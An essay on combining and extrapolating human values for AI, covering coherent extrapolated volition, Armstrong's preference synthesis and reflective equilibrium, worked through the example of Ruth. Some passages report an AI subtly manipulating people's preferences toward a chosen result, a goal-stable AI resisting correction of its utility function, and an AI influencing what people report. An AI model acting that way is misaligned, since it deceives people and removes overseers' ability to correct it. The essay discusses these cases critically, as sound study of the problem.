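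How much agreement to expect also depends on the question. Adler doubts that any idealised adviser would prefer torturing 100,000 babies to torturing ten, or torturing ten to torturing none. He finds it easier to believe that advisers could rank non-fatal injuries, a substantial loss of liberty, and pain and suffering in any order. Extrapolation might therefore produce agreement mainly where people already agree, and in some cases where their disagreement is about facts, as with Fred's boxes.

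Adler also proves a theorem that supports acting on agreement, though it doesn't predict that advisers will agree. Suppose there are at least three options and the advisers might rank them in any way. Adler asks for a rule that gives every adviser equal weight, respects unanimous preferences, compares two options only by how the advisers rank those two, and always produces a transitive moral ranking, which may have gaps. Under the only such rule, one option is at least as good as another exactly when every adviser thinks so. If two advisers have opposite strict preferences between two options, neither option is better and they aren't equally good.

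This is much stricter than Yudkowsky's version. Suppose each of a million people independently has a one-in-a-million chance of dissenting from a proposal. The chance that nobody dissents is then only about 37%. Yudkowsky avoids this difficulty by letting strong agreement outweigh weak opposition, but Adler's rule uses only the order of people's preferences, not their strength. Adler doubts that moral preferences have a strength that can be compared between people. He says it would be odd to claim that regulating factory farms makes a believer in animal rights morally better off than a sceptic. If he's right, there is no common scale for weighing the convictions of Yudkowsky's 10% against those of his 60%.

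The theorem doesn't give a neutral reason for waiting until people agree, because it assumes that the moral ranking must be transitive, a form of collective consistency that needs its own defence. Adler himself says that one might give up the requirement to compare options two at a time if a rule that meets it leaves too many options unranked.

### One person, several idealised selves

Extrapolating even one person's wishes may not give a single answer. In the 1990s the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati criticised full-information accounts of well-being, according to which what is good for someone is what she would want for herself if she fully knew what each life open to her would be like. But knowing what a life is like may require living it, with the outlook of someone who belongs in it.

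Suppose a woman could spend her life in a convent or as a war reporter. The peace of the convent may depend on never having wanted anything else, so a version of her who has also lived as a reporter might be unable to feel it. A version who has known only the convent might see only danger in the reporter's life. Having her try each life in turn doesn't obviously help, because the first may change how she reacts to the second. She might prefer whichever life she tried first.

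An AI could treat this dependence on order as spread and leave the choice to her. That seems right, but if many of people's preferences vary with the order in which they learn things, there will be fewer settled volitions to compare and so less that people can agree on.

In a comment on Arbital, a reader describes another of Sobel's objections, that an idealised adviser might think the actual person's life so inferior to its own that it recommends death. The reader suggests giving the adviser only the knowledge and skills that the person could acquire with enough time and resources. Yudkowsky's distrust of a distant "yes" would help here too. Both remedies limit how far the AI idealises people, and that limit may also determine how much their idealised wishes agree.

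### Choosing an idealisation because it produces agreement

Yudkowsky imagines asking al-Qaeda programmers who are afraid of making a mistake how far an AI should extrapolate people's wishes. Because only a quarter of the world is Muslim, he expects them to recommend extrapolating far enough for everyone to get past what the programmers see as muddled objections and recognise the truth of Islam. An atheist might choose the same distance, believing that everyone would by then have given up religion. Each expects reflection to lead other people to their own view.

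If designers may change how far they extrapolate people's wishes until those wishes agree, the agreement could result from the designers' choices. Yudkowsky allows some searching. An AI might extrapolate people until their medium-distance wishes cohere, try a different order of steps if that fails, and give up if that fails too. He requires the search to consider few alternatives, look only for coherence, and stop at a good enough result. It must not force people to agree, and a Last Judge should check that the answer makes sense.

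The limit on the number of attempts matters because repeated attempts make a false success more likely. Suppose a badly chosen method has a 10% chance of producing apparent agreement by accident, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one false success is $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27%, after three attempts, and $1 - 0.9^{12}$, or about 72%, after twelve. Arbital similarly warns against taking a dozen tries, because the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

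Arbital also says that if a method finds no agreement at all, even about being turned into paperclips, its designers have probably chosen a silly way to extrapolate people's wishes. This is reasonable when there are independent grounds to expect agreement. Almost everyone now wants to avoid being turned into paperclips, and it's hard to think of a fact that would change their minds, so a method that failed to find this wish would be faulty. But there is no comparable reason to expect agreement about liberty and happiness. If designers rejected every method that left people divided on that question, they would be assuming the agreement they hoped to find.

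Yudkowsky answers the charge that he assumes convergence by saying that the method is meant to fail visibly if there is too little agreement. One possible result is "There is nothing that humanity wants". When people's volitions are too unpredictable or muddled, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down instead of guessing. This is a good reply as long as the designers accept the failure and don't keep trying new definitions until one succeeds.

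Shutting the AI down when it finds too little agreement would not catch agreement that is false or cruel. If a flawed model of human reasoning made everyone appear to want the same thing, the AI would find agreement and carry on. The Last Judge is there to catch such cases, but has to rely on the values that extrapolation was supposed to improve. In Arbital's example, the Greeks are horrified that the future their AI proposes contains no glorious deaths in combat, so a Greek Last Judge might well have shut the AI down.

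## Can people's own preferences decide how their preferences are combined?

Under Yudkowsky's definition of coherent extrapolated volition, an AI extrapolates people's wishes in the way they would want it to. But people disagree about methods, both with one another and within themselves, so the AI must combine their wishes about method before it can act on them. If it asks people how to do that, it gets another set of wishes to combine. Deferring to people's wishes about method therefore may not spare designers from imposing a method of their own.

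The problem arises even for one person. Suppose Ruth gets a £1,000 bonus. On principle, she thinks she should spend it where it will do the most good, on malaria nets for strangers. Her gut reaction is to spend it on her children. Let $w$ be the weight she gives to principle and $1-w$ the weight she gives to her gut reactions. When Ruth reasons from principle, she suspects that her gut reactions are leftovers of evolution and deserve little weight. When she trusts her gut, any principle that requires her to treat her children like strangers seems obviously mistaken. Her opinion about the right $w$ therefore depends on the $w$ she is already using.

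### Armstrong's procedure

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, who had helped prove that behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes, published a research agenda that tackles the problem for one person at a time. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. The AI does most of the inferring, but its designers must build in the assumptions and the procedure for turning its inferences into a utility function.

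The procedure starts with what Armstrong calls partial preferences. A partial preference compares two situations in a person's mental model that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Evidence about what goes on in someone's head can distinguish preferences that would produce the same behaviour. But counting these mental comparisons as the person's preferences is a normative assumption, as Armstrong acknowledges.

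The AI works out how the person would answer short hypothetical questions, because long ones might create preferences instead of revealing them. It estimates how strongly the person holds each preference, and gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious. It then groups similar preferences and extends them to situations the person has never considered. For example, a fear of being mugged in a certain alley might become an aversion to violence and theft everywhere.

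Next, the AI puts these preferences on a common scale, which Armstrong calls normalising, and adds them up:

$$U = \sum_i w_i u_i,$$

where $u_i$ is a normalised preference and $w_i$ is its weight. The scale could come from a general principle or from the person's own judgments about trade-offs. Armstrong expects compromises to emerge from the sum, since preferences are rarely complete opposites. For example, someone with both charitable and murderous impulses could do charity work and play aggressive online games.

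Whether Ruth gets a compromise depends on the weights and on how the value of a gift grows with its size. Suppose $w = 0.4$. If every pound is worth as much as the last, a pound for her children adds 0.6 to the sum and a pound for strangers adds 0.4, so her children should get everything. But if later pounds matter less, so that a gift's value grows with the square root of its size, the AI maximises $0.4\sqrt{x} + 0.6\sqrt{1-x}$, where $x$ is the strangers' share. The best share is $0.4^2/(0.4^2+0.6^2)$, or about 31%, so strangers get £308. For preferences about what kind of person to be, Armstrong suggests replacing the sum with a smoothed minimum, which favours whichever preference is least satisfied.

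Ruth also has meta-preferences, preferences about which preferences to have or how to combine them. She wants to be more impartial, but she doesn't want to become a mother who treats her children like anyone else's. Armstrong's procedure combines such meta-preferences first and uses the result to raise or lower the weights of the preferences below them. With several levels, it works from the top down, and each meta-preference can refer only to lower levels. A higher-level preference doesn't automatically override a lower one, so a vague wish to live by some formal standard need not outweigh a strong love for a particular person.

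This still leaves a lot to the designer. Suppose Ruth's gut reaction has weight 6 and her principle has weight 4, so $w = 0.4$. Suppose also that her wish to be more impartial has weight 3 and her wish to stay partial to her children has weight 1, which gives a net push of 2 towards her principle. If each unit of push moves half a unit of weight from her gut reaction to her principle, the weights become 5 and 5, and strangers get £500. If it moves a whole unit, they become 4 and 6, and strangers get £692. Ruth might have a preference about this conversion rate, but the AI would need another rate to convert that preference. Armstrong acknowledges that it is somewhat arbitrary how much weight a meta-preference needs before it seriously changes the method.

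The result also depends on which preferences count as meta-preferences. *Preference synthesis illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) applies the method to the Star Wars films, and someone in the comments worries that one of the "meta-preferences" looks more like an ordinary preference. If the AI classified both of Ruth's meta-preferences as ordinary ones, it would add 3 to the weight of principle and 1 to the weight of gut reaction, making both weights 7. Strangers would then get £500 whatever the conversion rate.

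Some meta-preferences are about the procedure for combining preferences. A philosopher might want simple preferences to count for more, for instance. Armstrong combines these meta-preferences by the standard method, even if they are preferences against that method, and then lets the result change how the AI treats lower-level preferences. One advantage is that the procedure still reaches an answer when someone cares equally about having a simple moral system and preserving the complexity of their values. It also prevents preferences from increasing their own weight. The wish for a simple moral system is itself simple, so if a rule favouring simple preferences applied to that wish, the wish would gain weight and add further support to the rule.

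These are good reasons to have some standard method, but not to choose Armstrong's in particular. Obeying only the person's strongest meta-preference would also produce an answer, barring ties, and prevent feedback. Armstrong doesn't claim otherwise. He says he is constructing a utility function, not discovering one, and he hopes that different ways of constructing it will all produce adequate results.

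Critics also doubt that people's meta-preferences deserve so much influence. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* objects that people "often say things about meta-reasoning that would be disastrous if implemented". It attributes the problem to the scheme's reliance on many isolated judgments instead of an explicit model of the whole person. Another critic said he would worry less if the AI were learning from a careful moral philosopher, since many people's meta-preferences seem terrible. Armstrong replied that in those cases he would give more weight to ordinary preferences. That may be wise, but it means that someone other than the person who holds the meta-preferences decides which ones are terrible.

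### Does stability justify the result?

Armstrong knows that people's preferences are far from being utility functions. He wants to construct one for them mainly because utility functions tend to be stable in agents that can modify themselves. He expects human values to become fixed before long, and thinks it is better to choose an adequate set of stable preferences than to let unstable ones change until they happen to settle. Utility functions are also easier to move from one agent or situation to another than other kinds of goals are.

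Suppose an AI that maximises $U$ considers rewriting itself to maximise $V$. It judges the change by $U$. A successor that maximises $V$ will usually do worse by $U$ than one that keeps maximising $U$, and has no reason to do better, so the AI keeps $U$. This stability doesn't depend on what $U$ contains. The same reasoning would preserve a utility function that gave all the weight to Ruth's principle, one that gave it none, and one that valued only paperclips. Stability may be a reason to give an AI some utility function, but the designers can't use it to work out which one is Ruth's.

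It also does not rule out every alternative. An agent with incomplete preferences can follow Thornley's policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has turned down, and so avoid the losses that might push it to reform. Agents with utility functions may also change them when other agents offer something in return. Armstrong himself imagines someone agreeing to become more of an anarchist if the Anarchist party moves towards her values. One reader of the agenda accepted that value learning needs a formal way to combine preferences, but was not convinced that it should produce a utility function.

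Stability can also make mistakes permanent. Yudkowsky points out that a self-modifying AI with a constant utility function won't let anyone tamper with that function. If the designers had converted Ruth's meta-preferences at the wrong rate, the same property that kept her values from drifting would also keep her from correcting the error.

Portability doesn't single out one utility function either, and it depends on extending people's preferences to unfamiliar cases. A critic of the agenda said he valued positive conscious experiences but couldn't tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning couldn't yet solve this, though he thought the hard part was working out what people's concepts refer to. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) covers his later work on extending concepts such as mass to new situations,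 including whether there is only one way to do it. If there are several ways, a portable utility function will include choices that the person never made.

### When someone rejects the procedure

Armstrong's ordering of levels excludes meta-preferences that refer to themselves, directly or in a circle, and he lists them as an unsolved problem. For example, "all simple meta-preferences should count for less" is itself a simple meta-preference, so an AI that followed it would have to discount it too. Armstrong thinks outright paradoxes are probably solvable. He is more worried about the human tendency to reject values because someone has imposed them. Ruth might say "no" when an AI tells her what she really prefers, even if she would have been happy with the same result had she reached it herself.

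He suggests involving people in the construction so that they are more likely to accept the result. He also suggests that if the result seems safe, designers might want the AI to subtly manipulate people's preferences towards it. One reader asked why the AI shouldn't let people change the result instead, since anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less. Manipulation would also make Ruth's agreement worthless as a test, because an AI that can alter her preferences until she endorses its answer could get her to endorse many other answers the same way.

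### A first procedure that can replace itself

Yudkowsky gives people's wishes more control over the method than Armstrong does. His first procedure, which he calls the initial dynamic, could replace itself with whatever humanity wanted, such as a constitution or a legislative procedure. The replacement need not extrapolate anyone's volition. The programmers therefore don't have to get everything right the first time. But they must supply a first procedure that is precise enough to run and good enough to answer extremely complex questions, because "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum".

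The first procedure can still entrench itself, as Yudkowsky feared. If it requires 90% support for any change, the 90% rule will stay in force even when 70% of people would rather decide by simple majority.

Yudkowsky also admits that different first procedures might lead to different final ones, each best by its own criterion. The AI could survey the possibilities and predict what humane philosophers would think of them, in case one clearly stood out. If none did, he would accept any that led to a nice place to live. This may be sensible, but people who disagree about what makes a place nice will want to know who decides. The method the AI would need for predicting the philosophers' opinions might also favour one answer over another.

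### More than one weight can endorse itself

A small model shows how several procedures could each endorse themselves. Let $f(w)$ be the weight Ruth would want to give principle if she gave it weight $w$ when deciding. A weight $w$ endorses itself if $f(w) = w$.

Suppose she considers the question three times. Each time, independently, she sides with principle with probability $w$, and her new weight is the probability that she does so at least twice. She sides with it all three times with probability $w^3$ and exactly twice with probability $3w^2(1-w)$, so

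$$f(w) = w^3 + 3w^2(1-w) = 3w^2 - 2w^3.$$

Setting this equal to $w$ and rearranging gives $w(2w-1)(w-1) = 0$. The self-endorsing weights are therefore 0, 1/2 and 1. If Ruth keeps revising her weight, the one she reaches depends on where she starts:

| Number of revisions | Starting at 0.4 | Starting at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.352 | 0.648 |
| 2 | 0.284 | 0.716 |
| 3 | 0.197 | 0.803 |
| 4 | 0.101 | 0.899 |
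| 5 | 0.028 | 0.972 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

A modest leaning becomes almost absolute after six rounds of reflection. Ruth ends up ignoring either the strangers or her children, and in both cases she approves of the weight she is using. If she starts at exactly 1/2 she stays there, but small deviations from 1/2 grow by about half with each revision, so 0.51 drifts to 1 and 0.49 drifts to 0. Requiring stability would therefore rule out 1/2 without deciding between 0 and 1. The two conversion rates considered earlier put Ruth at 0.5 and 0.6. If she then began revising her weight, the designer's choice of rate would determine whether she stayed balanced or ended up giving everything to strangers.

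If $f$ is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, there is always at least one self-endorsing weight, where $f(w) = w$. This is the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Since $f(w)$ always lies between 0 and 1, $f(w) - w$ can't be negative at $w = 0$ or positive at $w = 1$, so it must equal zero somewhere from $w = 0$ to $w = 1$. The existence of a self-endorsing weight is therefore no sign that Ruth has reasoned well.

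The theorem can fail for someone who is abruptly contrary. If Ruth wanted principle to have full weight whenever it had less than half, and no weight otherwise, no weight would satisfy her. She would resemble the person who rejects whatever values the AI proposes. If she were contrary more smoothly, with $f(w) = 1-w$, she would be content with a weight of 1/2, but starting from 0.4 she would alternate between 0.6 and 0.4 forever.

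For other people, the starting point might not matter. If Ruth had $f(w) = 0.3 + 0.5w$, each revision would halve her distance from 0.6, so she would approach 0.6 from any starting weight. More generally, if changing $w$ always changes $f(w)$ by no more than some fixed fraction of that amount, such as a half, there is exactly one self-endorsing weight, and repeated revision leads towards it from any starting point. Whether people's own preferences can settle how to combine them therefore depends on how strongly their current method shapes their opinions about method, which is an empirical question that no theorem can answer. Even a unique answer could be a bad one. For example, a fanatic who wants principle to have full weight, whatever weight he currently gives it, also has exactly one self-endorsing weight.

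### Who chooses the way to reflect?

Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) raises the same problem for the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever she would value after some ideal process of reflection. The process is supposed to determine what is truly valuable, so nobody can choose one by checking whether it discovers that, and something else must make one process ideal.

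Giving Ruth all the facts would correct any mistakes about how many lives the nets save or what her children need. But if she can't work out from her current knowledge how much weight principle deserves, she may not be able to with perfect knowledge either.

Another option is to reflect in whatever way Ruth now prefers, but she may be divided about that too. Carlsmith also asks why a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences, should take priority. Someone who wants a co-worker to suffer, but wishes she didn't want that, has two desires, and we need an argument for why the second should remove the first. Most people would agree that it should, but perhaps because the first desire is cruel, not because the second is a meta-preference. Relying on Ruth's present opinions about how to reflect would also mean that those opinions could never be wrong.

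Ruth's idealised opinions would be less prone to error, but the AI can't learn them without first choosing a way to idealise her. It could look for a process she would endorse after going through it, but Carlsmith thinks this test is too easy to pass. Someone could brainwash Ruth into valuing only paperclips, and she would probably then approve of the brainwashing because it had taught her to care about paperclips.

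He concludes that a person can treat her idealised selves as advisers, but has to choose which of them to trust. In his view, some of these choices create her values, so there may be no earlier fact about her that would let an AI make those choices for her.

### Choosing a starting point

The obvious starting point is what people endorse now. Armstrong builds his utility function from a person's preferences at a particular time, partly because long reflection can make values drift. If Ruth is confident in some of her convictions, she could also lose something important by deferring to a process she doesn't understand.

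But her present opinions may change from day to day. If her weight is 0.49 on Monday and 0.51 on Tuesday, repeated revision would push the two weights to opposite extremes. The AI could avoid this by using her present weight without revising it. But if that weight is 0.4, she thinks it should be 0.352, so she doesn't fully endorse using 0.4. The best reason to start with her present opinions is a moral one. She has a right to run her own life, and this would be true even if every weight led her to prefer a different one.

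Designers could instead tell the AI to act only on what all the end points share. Whether Ruth ends up at 0 or 1, she won't want to burn the £1,000. Carlsmith similarly thinks that none of his remotely plausible idealised selves would want to spend their resources torturing cats. One commenter on coherent extrapolated volition said he would be fairly happy with a random choice among procedures in which a group of thoughtful people reflected together until a large majority agreed on a plan. He argued that differences between the procedures' answers don't make a future full of paperclips as good as any of those answers.

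This is persuasive if there is a good way to decide which end points count. If every self-endorsing end point counts, including the one where Ruth values only paperclips, they may have nothing in common. Excluding that one requires a standard that that version of Ruth would reject. Common ground also doesn't help with the choice Ruth faces, since she gives all the money to her children at one end point and all of it to strangers at the other.

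The starting point doesn't need to be as good if the choice stays open to correction. The AI could show Ruth that one revision would take her from 0.4 to 0.352, and that six would leave her caring almost nothing about strangers. She might accept the first revision but be appalled by the result of all six, and decide to stop or to reflect differently. Carlsmith defends this kind of second thought, arguing that if a method of balancing principles against intuitions would make someone give up a value she cherishes, that can be a reason to reject the method.

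Correction has its own problems. Armstrong notes that an AI trying to score well by the values it learns from people has an incentive to influence what they tell it, though he thinks designers can remove it. Someone must also decide who can make corrections and how, and those rules may be as hard to change as the 90% rule. But if people can correct the method, designers have to show that people who came to prefer another method could adopt it, instead of showing that the starting point is right. Designers can at least partly test in advance whether people could make that change.

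When a decision can't wait for correction or be undone, the AI could avoid anything that Ruth would regret at every plausible end point. It would still need her to judge which end points are plausible, and it should leave the £1,000 for her to spend.

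## Can values justify one another by fitting together?

Ruth could use her principle and her love for her children to correct each other, instead of treating both as fixed and deciding how much weight to give each. If her principle requires her to miss her daughter's birthday to earn a little more for malaria nets, that may be a reason to change the principle. If she notices that she ignores strangers mainly because she never sees them, that may be a reason to distrust her feelings. After enough changes, her principles and her judgments might support one another. Many philosophers think this kind of mutual support can justify moral beliefs, and some writers on AI hope a machine could use it to learn values.

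### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls described this method in *A Theory of Justice* in 1971 and called it reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. It starts from considered judgments, which someone makes when she is calm and well informed and has nothing to gain from the answer. She looks for general principles that account for these judgments and extend to new cases. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises one of them, and continues until her principles and judgments agree.

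*Reflective Equilibrium* (Knight, 2017) gives the example of someone who is considering the principle that lying is always wrong, but judges that a certain lie would not be wrong. Suppose the lie would send a murderer away from the house where his victim is hiding. She will probably keep the judgment and amend the principle to allow lies that save lives. But suppose she also thinks it's fine to lie to her insurer about a broken window. That lie is still wrong under the amended principle, and all she can say to defend it is that everyone does it. She might then keep the principle and change her mind about the lie.

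Any judgment or principle can be revised, and Rawls treated even the conviction that religious intolerance is unjust as only a "provisional" fixed point. Norman Daniels, who developed the method further, distinguished a narrow version from a wide one. In the narrow version, a person finds principles that fit her initial judgments, which change only slightly. In the wide version, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. For example, if a psychologist showed that her verdicts depended on the order in which she heard the cases, she would have a reason to doubt them. Rawls doubted that anyone could finish the wide version, since it ideally covers every plausible principle and every relevant argument.

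### Calculating how well things fit

None of this provides a way to measure fit. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, observe that philosophers have often invoked reflective equilibrium but have almost never tried to state it formally. Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, offer a general definition of coherence that covers ethical principles and judgments as well as scientific theories and perception.

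Their model has a set of elements, such as principles and judgments. A positive link joins two elements that support each other, a negative link joins two that conflict, and each link has a weight. The task is to divide the elements into an accepted set $A$ and a rejected set $R$. A division satisfies a positive link if it puts both elements in the same set, and a negative link if it puts them in different sets. Its coherence is the total weight of the links it satisfies:

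$$W(A,R) = \sum_{\text{satisfied links}} w_{ij}.$$

Thagard and Verbeurgt illustrate this with four elements, two of which are rival hypotheses. Ruth's values could have the same structure:

- $e_1$: I owe everyone in need the same help, wherever they are.
- $e_2$: I owe more help to people near me.
- $e_3$: I should give money for malaria nets.
- $e_4$: I should help the injured man outside my door.

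The two principles conflict, so $e_1$ and $e_2$ have a negative link. The first principle supports both judgments, so $e_1$ has positive links to $e_3$ and $e_4$. The second principle supports only the judgment about the injured man, so $e_2$ has a positive link to $e_4$. It doesn't forbid giving money for nets, but it gives no reason to do so.

No division satisfies all four links. Satisfying both links to $e_4$ would put $e_1$ and $e_2$ in the same set, although they conflict. The most that any division can satisfy is three, and six of the sixteen possible divisions do:

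| Accepted | Rejected | All links weigh 1 | Conflict weighs 2 | Conflict weighs 2, and accepting $e_3$ or $e_4$ adds 1 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1, e_3, e_4$ | $e_2$ | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| $e_2$ | $e_1, e_3, e_4$ | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| $e_1, e_3$ | $e_2, e_4$ | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| $e_2, e_4$ | $e_1, e_3$ | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| all four | none | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| none | all four | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Counting the conflict between the principles double eliminates the last two rows but leaves the other four tied. No choice of link weights could produce a single winner. If Ruth accepted everything she had rejected and rejected everything she had accepted, the same pairs would still be in the same set, so every division is exactly as coherent as its mirror image. For example, accepting only the two judgments and the impartial principle is as coherent as accepting only the preference for people nearby.

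The tie breaks only when some elements have support of their own. In the last column, Ruth's two judgments about cases each add 1 if she accepts them, whatever else she accepts. The division that accepts the impartial principle and both judgments then scores 6, and no other division scores more than 5. But if she also gave $e_2$ an initial weight of more than 1, every best division would accept $e_2$. The calculation works out the consequences of her initial weights but doesn't test whether those weights are right.

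Thagard and Verbeurgt recognise the need for such weights. They call a problem "pure" if no element has priority, "foundational" if some elements are sure to be accepted, and "discriminating" if some elements have priority but can still be rejected. Every coherence theory that researchers had implemented in programs by then was discriminating. For scientific theories, observations get priority because the world helps to cause them. Thagard and Verbeurgt say it is less obvious what could connect ethical judgments to anything outside the system.

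The most coherent division is also hard to compute. A hundred elements have $2^{100}$ possible divisions, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, and the problem is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method always finds the best one. Thagard and Verbeurgt describe an approximation that guarantees at least 87.8% of the best possible weight. But two divisions with nearly the same weight can contain opposite values, as the table shows, so an AI that came close to the greatest coherence could still adopt values very different from those in the most coherent set.

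### Petersen's proposal for learning values

In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) applies coherence reasoning to a puzzle about whether a machine can learn its final values, the things it pursues for their own sake. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, learned to value its queen because queens help win games. To learn that winning was the wrong goal, it would have needed a further standard to judge winning by, and that standard would have been its real final goal.

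Petersen answers that a final goal can be vague enough that an agent still has to learn what it involves. Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, may have wanted happiness all along and discovered only late in life that it lay in spreading good cheer rather than hoarding money. A machine could similarly start with an abstract goal and gradually work out what it involves.

Petersen would combine many simple goals to give an AI the right abstract one. An AI that valued only the appearance of smiles might cover the universe with tiny pictures of smiling faces. He would also reward it for laughter, contented sighs, people's reports that they are happy, certain brain scans and the absence of coercion, with constraints on how these rewards combine. Petersen says the AI "may be" forced to form a theory of what usually causes all these signals in order to balance them. A drug could also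 cause many of them by making people smile, laugh and report happiness, so the result depends heavily on how many signals the designers include and how they combine them.

Petersen's example of combining values is the decision theorist Howard Raiffa's choice between jobs at Harvard and Columbia. Petersen imagines that Harvard scored 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, while Columbia scored 5, 6 and 9. Adding the scores favours Columbia by 20 to 19. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61, and with weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61. Petersen argues that the right weights can't be arbitrary, because people who agonise over such choices believe that one combination would be better for them. That belief is only weak evidence that a right combination exists, since someone may agonise because she can't find the right answer or because nothing about her has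 settled it yet.

Petersen then asks whether his account is circular, since the AI's beliefs help specify its final values but also exist to help it achieve them. He also has to say which should give way when they conflict. For example, someone who wants grapes but believes they are out of reach may look for a ladder or stop wanting them. Petersen thinks that the answer depends on overall coherence, and that one could therefore call maximal coherence the agent's true final goal, the ultimate "umpire".

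But Petersen immediately concedes that no agent could seek coherence purely for its own sake. An agent has to make coherent sense of goals it already has, such as getting food or pictures of paperclips. He has to concede this because, as the symmetry in Ruth's table shows, rejecting every value is as coherent as accepting every value when there are no initial weights. Coherence can settle conflicts among the values that designers supply, but the designers still have to choose good ones. Petersen calls finding the right mixture the "recipe problem" and warns that with a superintelligence, the first error might be the last.

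Another danger, as with the grapes, is that the AI can increase coherence either by getting people what they want or, often more easily, by deciding that they never wanted it. Petersen calls this second route "thinkful wishing" and criticises other designs for encouraging it. His own design would also need protection against it, perhaps by giving people's stated wishes enough weight that inconvenience alone could not outweigh them.

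### Prejudice that fits together

Petersen also suggests that reflective equilibrium could help decide which values an AI ought to learn. An AI with a basic aversion to violence might conclude that wider principles justify certain violent acts, and might eventually reach values that people would admire as more coherent than their own. But more coherent values are not necessarily better. Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think a moral claim is more credible when a person believes it more strongly. If it isn't, a perfectly coherent system could be what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a "coherent fiction". Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath sharpened the objection in 2010 by arguing that someone could be calm, informed and disinterested and still judge that morality requires killing people at random, and that this would have to count as a considered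 judgment in reflective equilibrium.

T. M. Scanlon replies that the justification comes from the process, not the starting points. People examine their judgments, learn more about them and often change them. This works well against prejudices that rest on false beliefs. *Understanding* (2026), which applies the philosopher Catherine Elgin's work to engineering safety, reports her argument that a wrong account is hard to make coherent, because anyone who tries has to ignore much that they would normally consider. For example, a man who thinks women can't do mathematics has to explain away his female colleagues and many examination results.

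The reply is weaker against a value that makes no factual claim. A man who thinks cruelty is good for its own sake has no contrary evidence to explain away. Defenders compare him to a scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism, who can follow every procedure and still reach absurd conclusions without discrediting science. The comparison is fair, since no method could correct every possible starting point. But in making it, defenders concede that the quality of a coherent result depends on the beliefs and values a person starts with.

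Most defenders of the method refuse to exclude unjustified judgments from the start, because the reflection is partly meant to determine what counts as justified. A philosopher working out her own views can wait for that answer, but the designers of a value learner have to decide whose judgments to collect before the reflection begins, so they can't leave the whole question to the method.

### Rival systems that fit equally well

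As Rawls admitted, two people can follow the method carefully and reach incompatible results, and so can one person who starts from different judgments or considers them in a different order. Ruth's self-endorsing weights are a simple example of this problem. In 2015, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and wording of moral problems influenced even professional philosophers' judgments, and that reflection did not reduce the effect.

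Scanlon suggests going back to where the two people diverged and asking who made the better decision. If neither made a mistake, he is willing to say both are justified. That seems right as a judgment about the two people, but it does not settle what an AI serving both should do.

Brophy (2025) reports another reply in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, which is that people can compare rival systems by explanatory power, scope, simplicity and fit with the evidence, as scientists compare theories. Poor fit with the evidence is a good reason to reject a system that relies on false psychology. Simplicity is a more doubtful reason to prefer one system to another. A single principle of maximising happiness is simpler than Ruth's mixture of duties to strangers and to her children, but she may see no reason why her values should be simple.

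Critics also complain that the method is empty because it can accommodate almost any criticism. When Peter Singer argued that some moral intuitions are leftovers of evolution, defenders replied that people could take his argument into account while seeking equilibrium. Scanlon accepts much of the complaint, but points out that the method still rules out treating any class of beliefs as justified in advance. This is a real restriction on philosophers, but it gives an engineer little help in choosing the weights on the links.

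### When is mutual support circular?

In the most familiar, linear picture of justification, one belief rests on a second, the second on a third, and so on, and no belief may support anything it rests on. The chain must then go on forever or stop at a belief that needs no support. Foundationalists say it stops, while coherentists reject the linear picture and say a belief can be justified by its place in a whole system of beliefs. Philosophers usually class reflective equilibrium as coherentist, though some see a modest foundationalism in its reliance on considered judgments.

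Thagard and Verbeurgt answer the charge of circularity by pointing out that a computer can evaluate all the elements at once. There is no first step that depends on a later one, so there is no regress. But simultaneous calculation can still count the same support twice. Suppose that belief $a$ has 0.3 units of support of its own, belief $b$ has none, and each passes half its total support to the other:

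$$a = 0.3 + \tfrac12 b, \qquad b = \tfrac12 a.$$

The solution is $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.2$. So $a$ has gained 0.1 from $b$, although all of $b$'s support came from $a$. Solving the equations together makes this circularity harder to see but doesn't remove it. If $a$ had no support of its own either, both totals would be zero.

Daniels's independence constraint addresses this problem by requiring background theories to support a moral principle on grounds at least partly independent of the judgments behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a violation. Someone judges that nobody should be very badly off, and adopts a principle of justice that says so. She claims further support from two theories: that nobody should be badly off except through their own choice, and that nobody is responsible for their choices. Together these theories support the principle, but she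 believes the second only because of her original judgment. Her system therefore supports the principle no better than that judgment alone did.

If she had come to doubt free will by studying physics or the brain, the same two theories would give her principle new support, even though the links between her beliefs would look the same as before. Mutual support is therefore circular when everything that supports a claim traces back to the claim itself, but it makes the claim more credible when some of the support comes from elsewhere. An AI that recorded only which values fit together, and not why people held them, could not tell these two cases apart.

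### Are more coherent claims more likely to be true?

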